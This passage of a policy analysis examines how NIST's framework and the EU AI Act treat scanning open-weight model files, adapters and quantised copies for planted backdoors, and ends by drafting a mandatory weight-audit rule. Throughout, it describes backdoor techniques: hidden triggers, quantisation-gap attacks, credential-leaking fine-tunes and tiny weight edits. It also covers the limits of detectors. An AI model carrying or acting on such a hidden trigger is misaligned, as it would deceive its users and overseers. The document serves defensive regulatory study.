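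| MEASURE 2.7 | The adapter scored below the detector's pass mark. In trials on other adapters of the same rank for the same base, the detector caught 88 of 100 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 clean ones. A trigger search on the merged copy found nothing. The bank has not tested for triggers that are concepts. |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Software checks the merged copy's digest whenever the system starts. The security team repeats the tests if a file changes or a better detector becomes available. |

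The merged copy needs its own entry because quantisation can change a model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantisation. An attacker who knew how the bank would quantise the model could exploit this, and a scan of the original adapter might find nothing.

The security entry gives counts because the catch rate of 88 out of 100 is only an estimate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 80 to 94 per cent for the detector's true catch rate and about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent for its false positive rate. Both ranges apply only to adapters like those in the trials. In the last sentence of the entry, the bank follows MEASURE 1.1 by recording a risk that it did not measure.

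The monitoring entry is short because weights don't change by themselves, so running the same static detector on the same file every month would give the same score. Repeating the test makes more sense when somebody updates the adapter, compresses the model differently or publishes a better detector.

If the adapter had failed, the bank would not have known whether it was malicious, because most flags on ordinary uploads may be false alarms. But the bank would not have needed to know, because it could have trained its own adapter on its complaints, probably for less than the cost of a long investigation. A hub that flags somebody else's work has no such easy alternative.

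Suppose a second bank uses the same adapter and records under MEASURE 2.7 that its staff tried 500 hostile prompts and found no security failures. It has followed the framework as faithfully as the first bank, because it has evaluated and documented the system's security. A supervisor would learn much more from the first bank's record, which identifies the files and gives the tests' error rates, but NIST's framework includes no basis for preferring that record.

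### A revision, and two new names

NIST is revising the framework, which makes it easy to cite the wrong version. In August 2026, NIST's site still presented version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The list of AI news on the site on 5 December 2026 includes no new version. Some websites already describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as though NIST had published it. AI Security Wire, for example, discusses what the new version leaves out.

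The White House's requested changes to the framework have little to do with testing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them could affect outcomes such as GOVERN 3.1, on diverse teams, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. The request gives NIST no particular reason to change the outcomes on components and security, or to add one on weights.

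Industry groups also want the framework's core structure and functions to stay as they are. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The associations praised the framework as flexible and voluntary and said companies had invested heavily in using it. For those reasons, they would probably object to an outcome that named a particular test.

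The centre that evaluates models has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a reorganisation that NIST (2025) announced in June 2025. By October 2026 it was CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in its name. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order had directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. A search for new NIST guidance on weight tests therefore needs to cover both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". For example, the centre's latest draft, open for comments until 22 February 2027, is about evaluating "SI-driven uplift" and does not have "AI" in its title.

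## Weight tests in EU conformity assessment of high-risk systems

Under NIST's framework, each organisation decides whether anyone examines a model's weights. The EU AI Act requires some providers of high-risk systems to have an outside body assess their system before they sell it. Few kinds of stand-alone system have to go through this procedure, and the body can demand access to the model's parameters (its weights) only when other methods have proved insufficient.

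### Which systems are high-risk

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the two ways a system can become high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if existing EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product. Medical devices and lifts are examples of such products. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems for particular uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

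Whether a system is high-risk, and therefore needs a conformity assessment, depends on what the finished system is for. An adapter that helps a model rank job applicants probably makes a high-risk system, while one that turns the same model into a recipe assistant doesn't, even if the adapter has a backdoor. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must carry out the assessment, so a hub that only hosts the adapter doesn't have to.

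The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in products from 2 August 2028. The European Union set these dates in its amending regulation of July 2026 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The same regulation moved machinery out of the main procedure and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

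### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out two procedures for stand-alone systems. Under Annex VI, which covers internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, without outside involvement. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both. A notified body is an organisation designated under EU law to carry out third-party conformity assessments.

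Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own systems through internal control. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, a summary of the Spanish AI agency's guidance, describes self-assessment as the norm for most high-risk systems. Only biometric systems may need a notified body under Annex VII. The amending regulation divides these systems into remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Their providers can still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards.

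| System | Who assesses it | Can an outside body demand the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider chooses a notified body |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | Yes, as a last resort |
| The other seven Annex III areas | The provider | Not in this procedure |
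| Regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | Yes, as a last resort, if a notified body is involved |

Products may turn out to be the larger group. A manufacturer follows the procedure in its product's own law, which often involves a notified body, and the AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. They can still do so for a product containing high-risk AI, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications (rules the Commission writes) that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that a system is still high-risk if its manufacturer chooses self-assessment, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

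In Article 43, the amending regulation changed only paragraph 3, which covers products. The old paragraph already gave notified bodies for products the Annex VII powers over data, further tests and parameters. The new one adds the rules on quality management, including periodic audits in which the body may test a certified system again. Annex VII is unchanged. The Commission's AI Act website may still show the old paragraph 3, under a notice that the text is out of date.

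The Commission could extend outside assessment without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it move systems in the other seven areas to all or part of the Annex VII procedure, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Article 43(5) lets it update Annexes VI and VII "in light of technical progress". Parliament or the Council can block either change within three months. The Commission could use an update to specify when a notified body should run a weight test. However, a provider might argue that removing the last-resort condition was a political choice and not a technical update.

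### From the data to the parameters

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body three powers in order, starting with access to data in point 4.3. The body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its work, gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if appropriate.

Under point 4.4, the body may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

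Point 4.5 covers the model. The body can get access to the "training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters", but only under these conditions:

- The access is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements.
- The body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and they have proved insufficient.
- The body makes a reasoned request.

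Even then, EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets applies to the access.

The Act therefore already provides for parameter access. The conditions make sense for a company whose weights are its most valuable secret, but the order of access suits downloaded models badly. A provider that builds on a third party's adapter has the complete weights file but may know nothing about the training data. The notified body would first ask for data that the provider cannot supply, and would get access to the weights last, even though anyone can download them.

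The second condition is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a body runs 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong. The provider can argue that the tests worked and the system passed. The body can reply that output testing was insufficient from the start, because no practical number of random prompts would reveal a strict trigger. The body has the better argument if hidden behaviour is a serious risk for that system, but Annex VII does not specify how many tests a body must run before it has exhausted the alternatives.

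Point 4.4 may offer a way around the problem. It doesn't limit the further tests to outputs, so a body could require the provider to run a weight test and share the results, and the body would not need access to the weights. The last-resort condition would apply only if the body wanted to run the test itself, for example because it doubted the provider's results.

"Relevant parameters" is also vague. An adapter detector might need only the adapter, while a trigger search needs the whole model. A tampering test requires permission to change the weights, which "access" may not include. Annex VII does not settle these questions or specify how a notified body should keep the weights confidential.

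### Poisoning in Article 15 and the technical file

Even without Annex VII, a provider might have to run a weight test to meet the Act's technical requirements. Article 15 calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning and model flaws, among other things. In data poisoning an attacker manipulates the training data, and in model poisoning the attacker manipulates "pre-trained components used in training".

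This is much more specific than anything in NIST's 72 outcomes. A provider that fine-tunes an open-weight model is using a pre-trained component, so it should have some way to detect whether that component was poisoned. Output tests are weak evidence that a model has no strict trigger, so a regulator could argue that a weight test is the appropriate measure for an unsigned model from an unknown uploader.

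A provider that had not tested its model's weights would have a good defence. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning but does not specify which, so the provider might say that it had checked signatures, tested outputs and monitored the system after release. It could add that published detectors often fail on unfamiliar attacks. Without a standard or official guidance that lists weight tests as normal practice, a regulator could probably penalise a provider that had ignored poisoning, but would struggle to penalise one that had chosen a different test.

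The wording also fits adapters imperfectly. An adapter that a provider downloads and trains further is a pre-trained component used in training, but that description fits less well if the provider merges the adapter into the base model without more training. The system as a whole must still be secure, and "model flaws" might cover a hidden backdoor, but a provider could dispute both points.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, already gave some providers another way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amending regulation repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. A high-risk system that falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that the product's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. If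 the declaration covered passwords and software updates but not poisoned models, the provider should therefore still have to meet the requirement on poisoning. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* specifies the technical file that a provider must keep and a notified body examines. The file must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. It must also describe the testing procedures and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, include signed and dated test reports, and list the cybersecurity measures, according to the annex text on Mishcon de Reya's site.

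A weight test would fit easily into the technical documentation, but the Act's documentation rules only require providers to report the tests they run, and they don't require this one. The rules may even discourage it, because a provider that scans an adapter and gets a bad score has to include the report, which it could avoid by not scanning. Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and notified bodies have to accept. That form could include a line for where each weights file came from and how the company checked it, which would add very little work.

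The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. It could recommend weight tests in those guidelines without amending the Act, although a court could interpret Article 15 differently.

### The harmonised standards

Most providers will probably learn what Article 15 means in practice from the harmonised standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A published standard takes legal effect only after the Commission has found that it satisfies the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

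By early December 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had completed this process. It covers the quality management system, meaning how a provider organises its work and keeps records. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act and says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

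Article 17 is not one of the technical requirements that decide a biometric provider's route. If the rules applied today, the provider would have to use a notified body, because no harmonised standard covers accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The remaining standards could be in place before December 2027, and a provider that applies them in full could then assess itself. The standards will therefore affect who examines a model as well as which tests it must pass.

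CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), is the most relevant standard for weight tests. It has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into measures for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Other clauses cover "poisoning resistance testing", acceptance criteria and when to test again during a system's life. A weight test, with a procedure for setting its pass mark, would fit well in these clauses.

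Two passages suggest that the draft might not require a static scan. A note to the definition of "detect" bases detection on "monitoring, analysis of system behaviour, data characteristics, or deviations from expected operation". Recording a model's internal activity might count as analysing its behaviour, but a static scan of a stored file doesn't fit the description well. The introduction also lets providers use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify those measures in the technical file. A company with no reference set for its base model could use that exception to avoid a static scan.

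According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate AI-specific security risks, and the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. This is consistent with the evidence that no scan can rule out every backdoor.

The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, so there may be little time to add a weight test. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency procedure for delayed AI standards, which skips the final formal vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the cybersecurity standard, a weight test requested during the consultation would have to wait for a revision.

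Outsiders may also find it hard to follow how the standards are drafted. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

If a finished standard dealt poorly with model poisoning, the Commission could cite it with a restriction that applies only to the clauses on poisoning. Article 43 would then require providers of biometric systems to have a notified body, which is an outside assessor, check the restricted part.

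### When a new adapter needs a new assessment

A high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines such a modification, roughly, as a change the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the system's purpose.

There is no threshold for how much of a model has to change before a modification counts as substantial. A percentage would not work well, since Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights. A different digest does not prove that a modification is substantial either, because harmless changes also alter the digest.

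For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider described in the technical file at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a provider could describe monthly retraining on its own data, with fixed settings and a weight test before each update. But it could hardly describe an adapter that someone else will make later, because it doesn't know what the adapter will contain.

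Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body is involved, the provider must tell it about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. A new adapter would nearly always need to be reported, since it is meant to change what the model does. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. It may also run more tests during its periodic audits, which would be a good time to try a better detector on an old weight file.

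A customer who adds an adapter to a finished system can become its new provider and take on the duty to assess it. The original provider must then supply documentation, warn of known failures and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Suppliers of models and components normally have to agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. People who publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A company might therefore be entitled to information from the developer of its base model but not from the hobbyist who made its adapter, which makes the adapter file more important as evidence.

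### A face-recognition system at a football ground

Suppose a company sells a camera system that recognises banned spectators as they enter football grounds. To build it, the company takes an open-weight general-purpose model that can process images, merges in an adapter from a public hub to improve recognition in poor light, and quantises the result. The adapter's maker planted a backdoor in it, so the system never recognises anyone wearing a green checked scarf.

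This is remote biometric identification, so the system is high-risk. If the company first sells it in March 2028, the system needs a conformity assessment. If the company had lawfully sold one unit in November 2027, it could have kept selling the same design without an assessment until it changed the design significantly. Adding a new adapter would arguably be a significant change.

If the company has applied only part of the cybersecurity standard, it must use a notified body whose designation covers both remote identification and systems based on general-purpose models. If the customer were a police force, the market surveillance authority would take the notified body's place. If the company had also developed the base model, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for the assessment and entrust it to a notified body.

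The assessment might then go like this, with invented results.

| Annex VII | What the notified body does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Point 4.3 | Asks for the datasets | The company has its own test photographs, but no training data for the base model or the adapter |
| Point 4.4 | Has the company test 3,000 random photographs of banned spectators | No failures |
| Point 4.4 | Requires the company to scan the adapter's weights | A suspicion score slightly above the scanner's pass mark |
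| Point 4.5 | Makes a reasoned request for the merged, quantised model | It can repeat the scan and search for a trigger |

By the 3/p rule, testing 3,000 random photographs without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 in ordinary use. This helps assess accuracy but provides almost no evidence about the scarf's effect.

The suspicion score would be hard to interpret unless the company had a good reference set for its own base model. Neither the Act nor its annexes set a pass mark, so the notified body could not use them to determine whether a slightly high score is a reason to refuse the certificate.

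For the last step, the body could explain that the training data is unavailable, that testing with random photographs cannot rule out a deliberately chosen trigger, and that the company's own scan raised a doubt. The trade-secret objection would be fairly weak, because the base model and adapter are public and the body could download both without a request. But it needs the company's merged and quantised copy to know what the cameras will run.

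The training data may give the body a simpler reason to refuse a certificate. Article 10 requires providers to develop high-risk systems with datasets that meet quality criteria, and the company can't show what data went into the adapter. If the body refuses for this reason, the company must retrain the system before it applies again. Training its own adapter on photographs it can account for would remove the scarf backdoor, even if nobody had found it.

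The same reasoning applies to the base model, but few companies that build on an open-weight model can show a notified body all of that model's training data. A strict body would therefore have to reject nearly every system built on one. A body that is more lenient about missing data will have to rely more on tests, including weight tests.

Suppose the notified body finds the backdoor, the company replaces the adapter, and the system gets its certificate. The company would then have to tell the body before switching to another adapter from the hub. A company that used a downloaded adapter to rank job applicants would assess its own system, and no notified body would have to see the original adapter or any replacement.

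## EU rules for general-purpose models

Conformity assessments apply to high-risk AI systems. The open-weight model inside the football cameras would never have its own assessment, because a general-purpose model published as a weights file is not yet a system with a purpose. Its developer must follow Chapter V of the EU AI Act instead, and answers to the European Commission's AI Office rather than a notified body. If legislators rewrote Annex VII to require a weight scan, the change would not help people who download the same model to run a recipe assistant.

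The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a fairly low bar for Chapter V. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train. For some large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their weights on every token, the guidelines approximate this training compute as

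C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A dense model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 7.2 × 10²³, well over the bar.

Uploading such a model to a public hub as part of a commercial activity places it on the market, even if the model is free. The guidelines treat the developer who uploads the model as its provider, not the company that runs the hub, so Chapter V gives the hub no duty to check models that other people upload.

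### Article 53 and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, for the authorities to request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
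- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 53 does not name any test that a provider must run. Its first two duties don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Publishing a model's weights is not enough for it to qualify as free and open-source. Under the guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission. A free and open-source licence can still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

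The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that such models are already highly transparent. The model files are open to inspection, but the exemption covers the documents that would help a tester most, which describe how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers must still publish a summary of the training content, but it is unlikely to expose a few hundred poisoned documents, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

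### Article 55 and systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission was reviewing in 2026. The 8-billion-weight model is far below it. A dense model with 400 billion weights and the same amount of training data would exceed it, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

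Article 55 then applies, whatever the licence. As the European Commission summarises it, the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. A tester can attack a model with prompts alone, so these duties don't clearly require anyone to examine the weights.

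### Commitments and suggestions in the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter contains both firm commitments and lists of examples, and most of its material on weights is in the examples.

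The table also covers the chapter's appendix on model evaluations. The entry on drawing out capabilities follows the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), and the one on outside evaluators follows the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What the Code offers as examples |
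|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Question sets, red-teaming, simulations, experiments on models deliberately trained to have a flaw |
| Drawing out capabilities | Methods that match the abilities of likely misusers | Fine-tuning, extra tools, better prompts |
| Safeguards | Safeguards robust enough for the way the developer will release the model | Resistance to fine-tuning attacks, holding back the weights at first |
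| Background research | Information relevant to each systemic risk | Reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, independent evaluators with adequate access, subject to two exceptions | Access to activations, gradients and the scores behind each next word |

For a model whose weights will be public, the Code's commitments come close to requiring a tampering test. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so an evaluation that ignored fine-tuning would not match the abilities of likely misusers. The safeguards must also suit an open release, and signatories may go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, but a signatory would find it hard to defend releasing a large open model without first trying to fine-tune away its safeguards.

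The commitments are much weaker on backdoors. Reviewing the training data might turn up poisoned documents, but it would miss a change made directly to the weights. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include neither static scans nor trigger searches.

Signatories may still have to adopt weight tests later, because the Code's standard for evaluations is "at least state-of-the-art". If scanners became reliable on very large models, a signatory would need a good reason not to use one. Samwald and colleagues also list a material improvement in evaluation methods among the possible reasons to update a model's safety report. The argument for requiring scanners is weak for now, because Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

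Access to activations and gradients would let an outside evaluator study a model's internal activity and search for triggers. But signatories commit only to "adequate" access, and a provider could argue that a chat interface is adequate for a particular risk. A provider can also forgo outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

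The Code also commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Providers can give this access through a query interface, on their own premises or by publishing the weights. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally from delaying their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections would help a researcher who found a backdoor in a popular model.

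The security commitment has a gap for open models. Signatories protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its weights, but a model is exempt if a more capable one is already available to download. This exemption makes less sense for tampering than for theft. A thief could download the better model instead, but an employee who planted a backdoor in the weaker model before its release could still harm everyone who used it.

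*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published the weights of large models, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the guidelines, they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

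### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider

Under the guidelines, someone who adds an adapter to somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If someone fine-tunes the whole model, its size cancels out of the comparison. The original training took about 6PD operations and the fine-tuning takes about 6Pd, where d is the number of tokens used for fine-tuning. The modifier crosses the line only if

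d / D > 1/3

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means fine-tuning on more than 5 trillion. By comparison, an adapter for a recipe assistant might use 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens.

| Training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original model (8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Threshold if nobody can estimate the original's compute | 3.3 × 10²² |
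| Adapter (10 million tokens) | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The adapter's maker would have to use 500,000 times as much compute to reach the main threshold. The actual gap is even larger, because roughly a third of the computation in ordinary training is spent calculating changes to the weights, and an adapter leaves nearly all of them fixed. The third row of the table applies to models without systemic risk. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a hundred times higher.

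The calculation comes out much the same for a real backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's final training run, which made a Qwen model leak credentials, took about two and a half hours on a rented processor. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of processors, the time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. If ProjectDiscovery had one processor as fast as the H100 in the guidelines' example (989 trillion operations a second), running at half its peak, the run took

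1 × 9,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 7,500 times too little for even the lower threshold in the table.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much the modification has added to the model's general abilities, but a poor guide to whether it has added a backdoor. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion and says it may change its approach.

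The compute threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, so the Commission could try to treat someone below it as a provider. For example, someone who strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk might change that risk significantly with very little training. However, the Commission's own question-and-answer page says that modifiers become providers only when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Even if someone below the threshold can be a provider, a person whose adapter adds a remark about penguins would be very unlikely to count as one.

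Even a modifier that became a provider would have few duties. Its documentation has to cover only the modification and the training data used for it, and the open-source exemption can remove most of that requirement. The evaluation duties apply only if the original model had systemic risk.

The guidelines also define a model broadly, so if the original developer fine-tunes, merges or quantises its own model, the result is normally still the same model in law. The developer does not have to start its paperwork again, but each version would still need its own weight test.

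### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

The AI Office can examine a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office's enforcement usually starts with a request for information, and that providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could use such a request to ask whether a developer had scanned the weights and what the developer had found.

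Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model classified as having systemic risks to investigate those risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

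*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, lets the European Commission demand access to model weights, which Article 92 does not mention. The Commission may also demand the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

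This is a much stronger power than a notified body has under Annex VII. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the AI Office can ask for the weights before it has tried every other kind of test. The rules do not expressly mention fine-tuning, though evaluators with a copy of the weights could do it.

The experts must be independent of the provider. When appointing them, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could rule out some of the most experienced laboratories, since developers are their natural customers. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts or choose members of its scientific panel directly.

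The AI Office can evaluate models only for set purposes, which makes it hard to use this power to check ordinary open-weight models for backdoors. An exempt provider's main remaining duties concern copyright and the summary of training data, and a search for backdoors would reveal little about whether it had met them. The power to investigate systemic risks does not apply to such a model unless the Commission first designates it as posing systemic risk. The AI Office could still download and scan the model, but finding a backdoor might not show that the provider had broken any duty in Chapter V.

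### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines also provide for some leniency over testing methods, because outside evaluation is a young field and evaluators may work inconsistently. If necessary, the AI Office will work on a common approach, which could include a procedure for weight tests.

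The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the power to act before release matters more for open models. The implementing regulation lets the Commission urgently order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

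To use that power, the AI Office would need to know about the problem before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, so the AI Office should know a very large model is coming. But signatories to the Code can wait until the day of release to submit the full safety report. The AI Office can give them up to 15 more business days if they submit a shorter interim version on time, and by then thousands of people could have copies of the weights.

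## What a mandatory weight audit would have to specify

Neither NIST's framework nor the EU AI Act requires anyone to scan a model's weights for hidden behaviour before release. A legislator who wanted such a rule would have to write it, and drafting one is a good way to test the premise that a requirement is practicable and worth its cost. A short version might say:

1. The certificate covers only the files whose digests it lists. The developer submits every version it plans to publish.
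2. The laboratory tests for the behaviours and kinds of trigger on a published list.
3. The laboratory may use any method that catches at least 90 per cent of each kind of backdoor, and wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean models, in trials on an official reference set.
4. The laboratory sets its pass mark before it sees the file. If a file fails, the laboratory runs a second, unrelated test.
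5. The laboratory holds an official accreditation and has no financial interest in the developer.
6. The certificate lapses if a file changes or if the method no longer meets the standard.

### One model in two files

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 8 billion weights in two versions. The full-precision file uses 16 bits per weight and takes up 16 gigabytes. The quantised file uses 4 bits per weight and takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program that makes the smaller file has to round the weights. If the available values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.36 and 0.44 both become 0.4. Nearly every weight changes slightly, and the two files have completely different digests.

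If the laboratory tests only the 16-bit file, its certificate is weak evidence about the file on the laptop, because attackers can use the rounding to hide misbehaviour from a test at full precision. The 2025 paper *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this on three popular language models, and *Widening the Gap* (2026) extended the attack to a broad range of more advanced formats.

The laboratory therefore has to test both files. A developer that offered ten versions would need ten sets of tests, and users also make quantised copies. The laboratory could make the most popular kinds of quantised copy itself, using a named version of a public tool, and list their digests too. Some quantising methods use sample text to decide how to round, so two people can get different files from the same original. Copies that don't match a listed digest would stay outside the certificate, but their users could find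 that out by computing the digest.

### The list of behaviours

The draft refers to a list of behaviours instead of requiring "no hidden behaviour", which no laboratory can establish from the weights. The list might include leaking credentials, writing insecure code and dropping refusals, each with both fixed phrases and concepts as triggers.

Publishing the list of behaviours gives developers fair notice but also helps attackers learn what to avoid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically meet a commitment without fulfilling its purpose, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as it proceeds. But a developer that might have to cancel a release needs more certainty than an open-ended inquiry provides. One compromise is that only the listed behaviours could decide whether a file passes, but the auditor could investigate and publish anything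 else it finds.

The legislator also has to decide which models need an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold like this suits audits for dangerous capabilities, because small models have fewer of them, but it suits backdoor scans badly. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 140 times fewer operations than the Illinois threshold, yet ProjectDiscovery made a slightly smaller model leak credentials. A threshold for backdoor scans would have to depend on how people will use the model or how many will download it, and the developer may know neither before release.

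### Reference models

The draft sets a standard of performance because detection methods age quickly, and a law that named one would soon be out of date. But somebody then has to measure the performance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector catches at least 90 per cent of one kind of backdoor, a laboratory needs 29 models with that backdoor and no misses (0.9²⁹ is 0.047). To show a false positive rate below 1 per cent, it needs 299 clean models and no false alarms. If the list has four kinds of backdoor, the reference set for one base model needs

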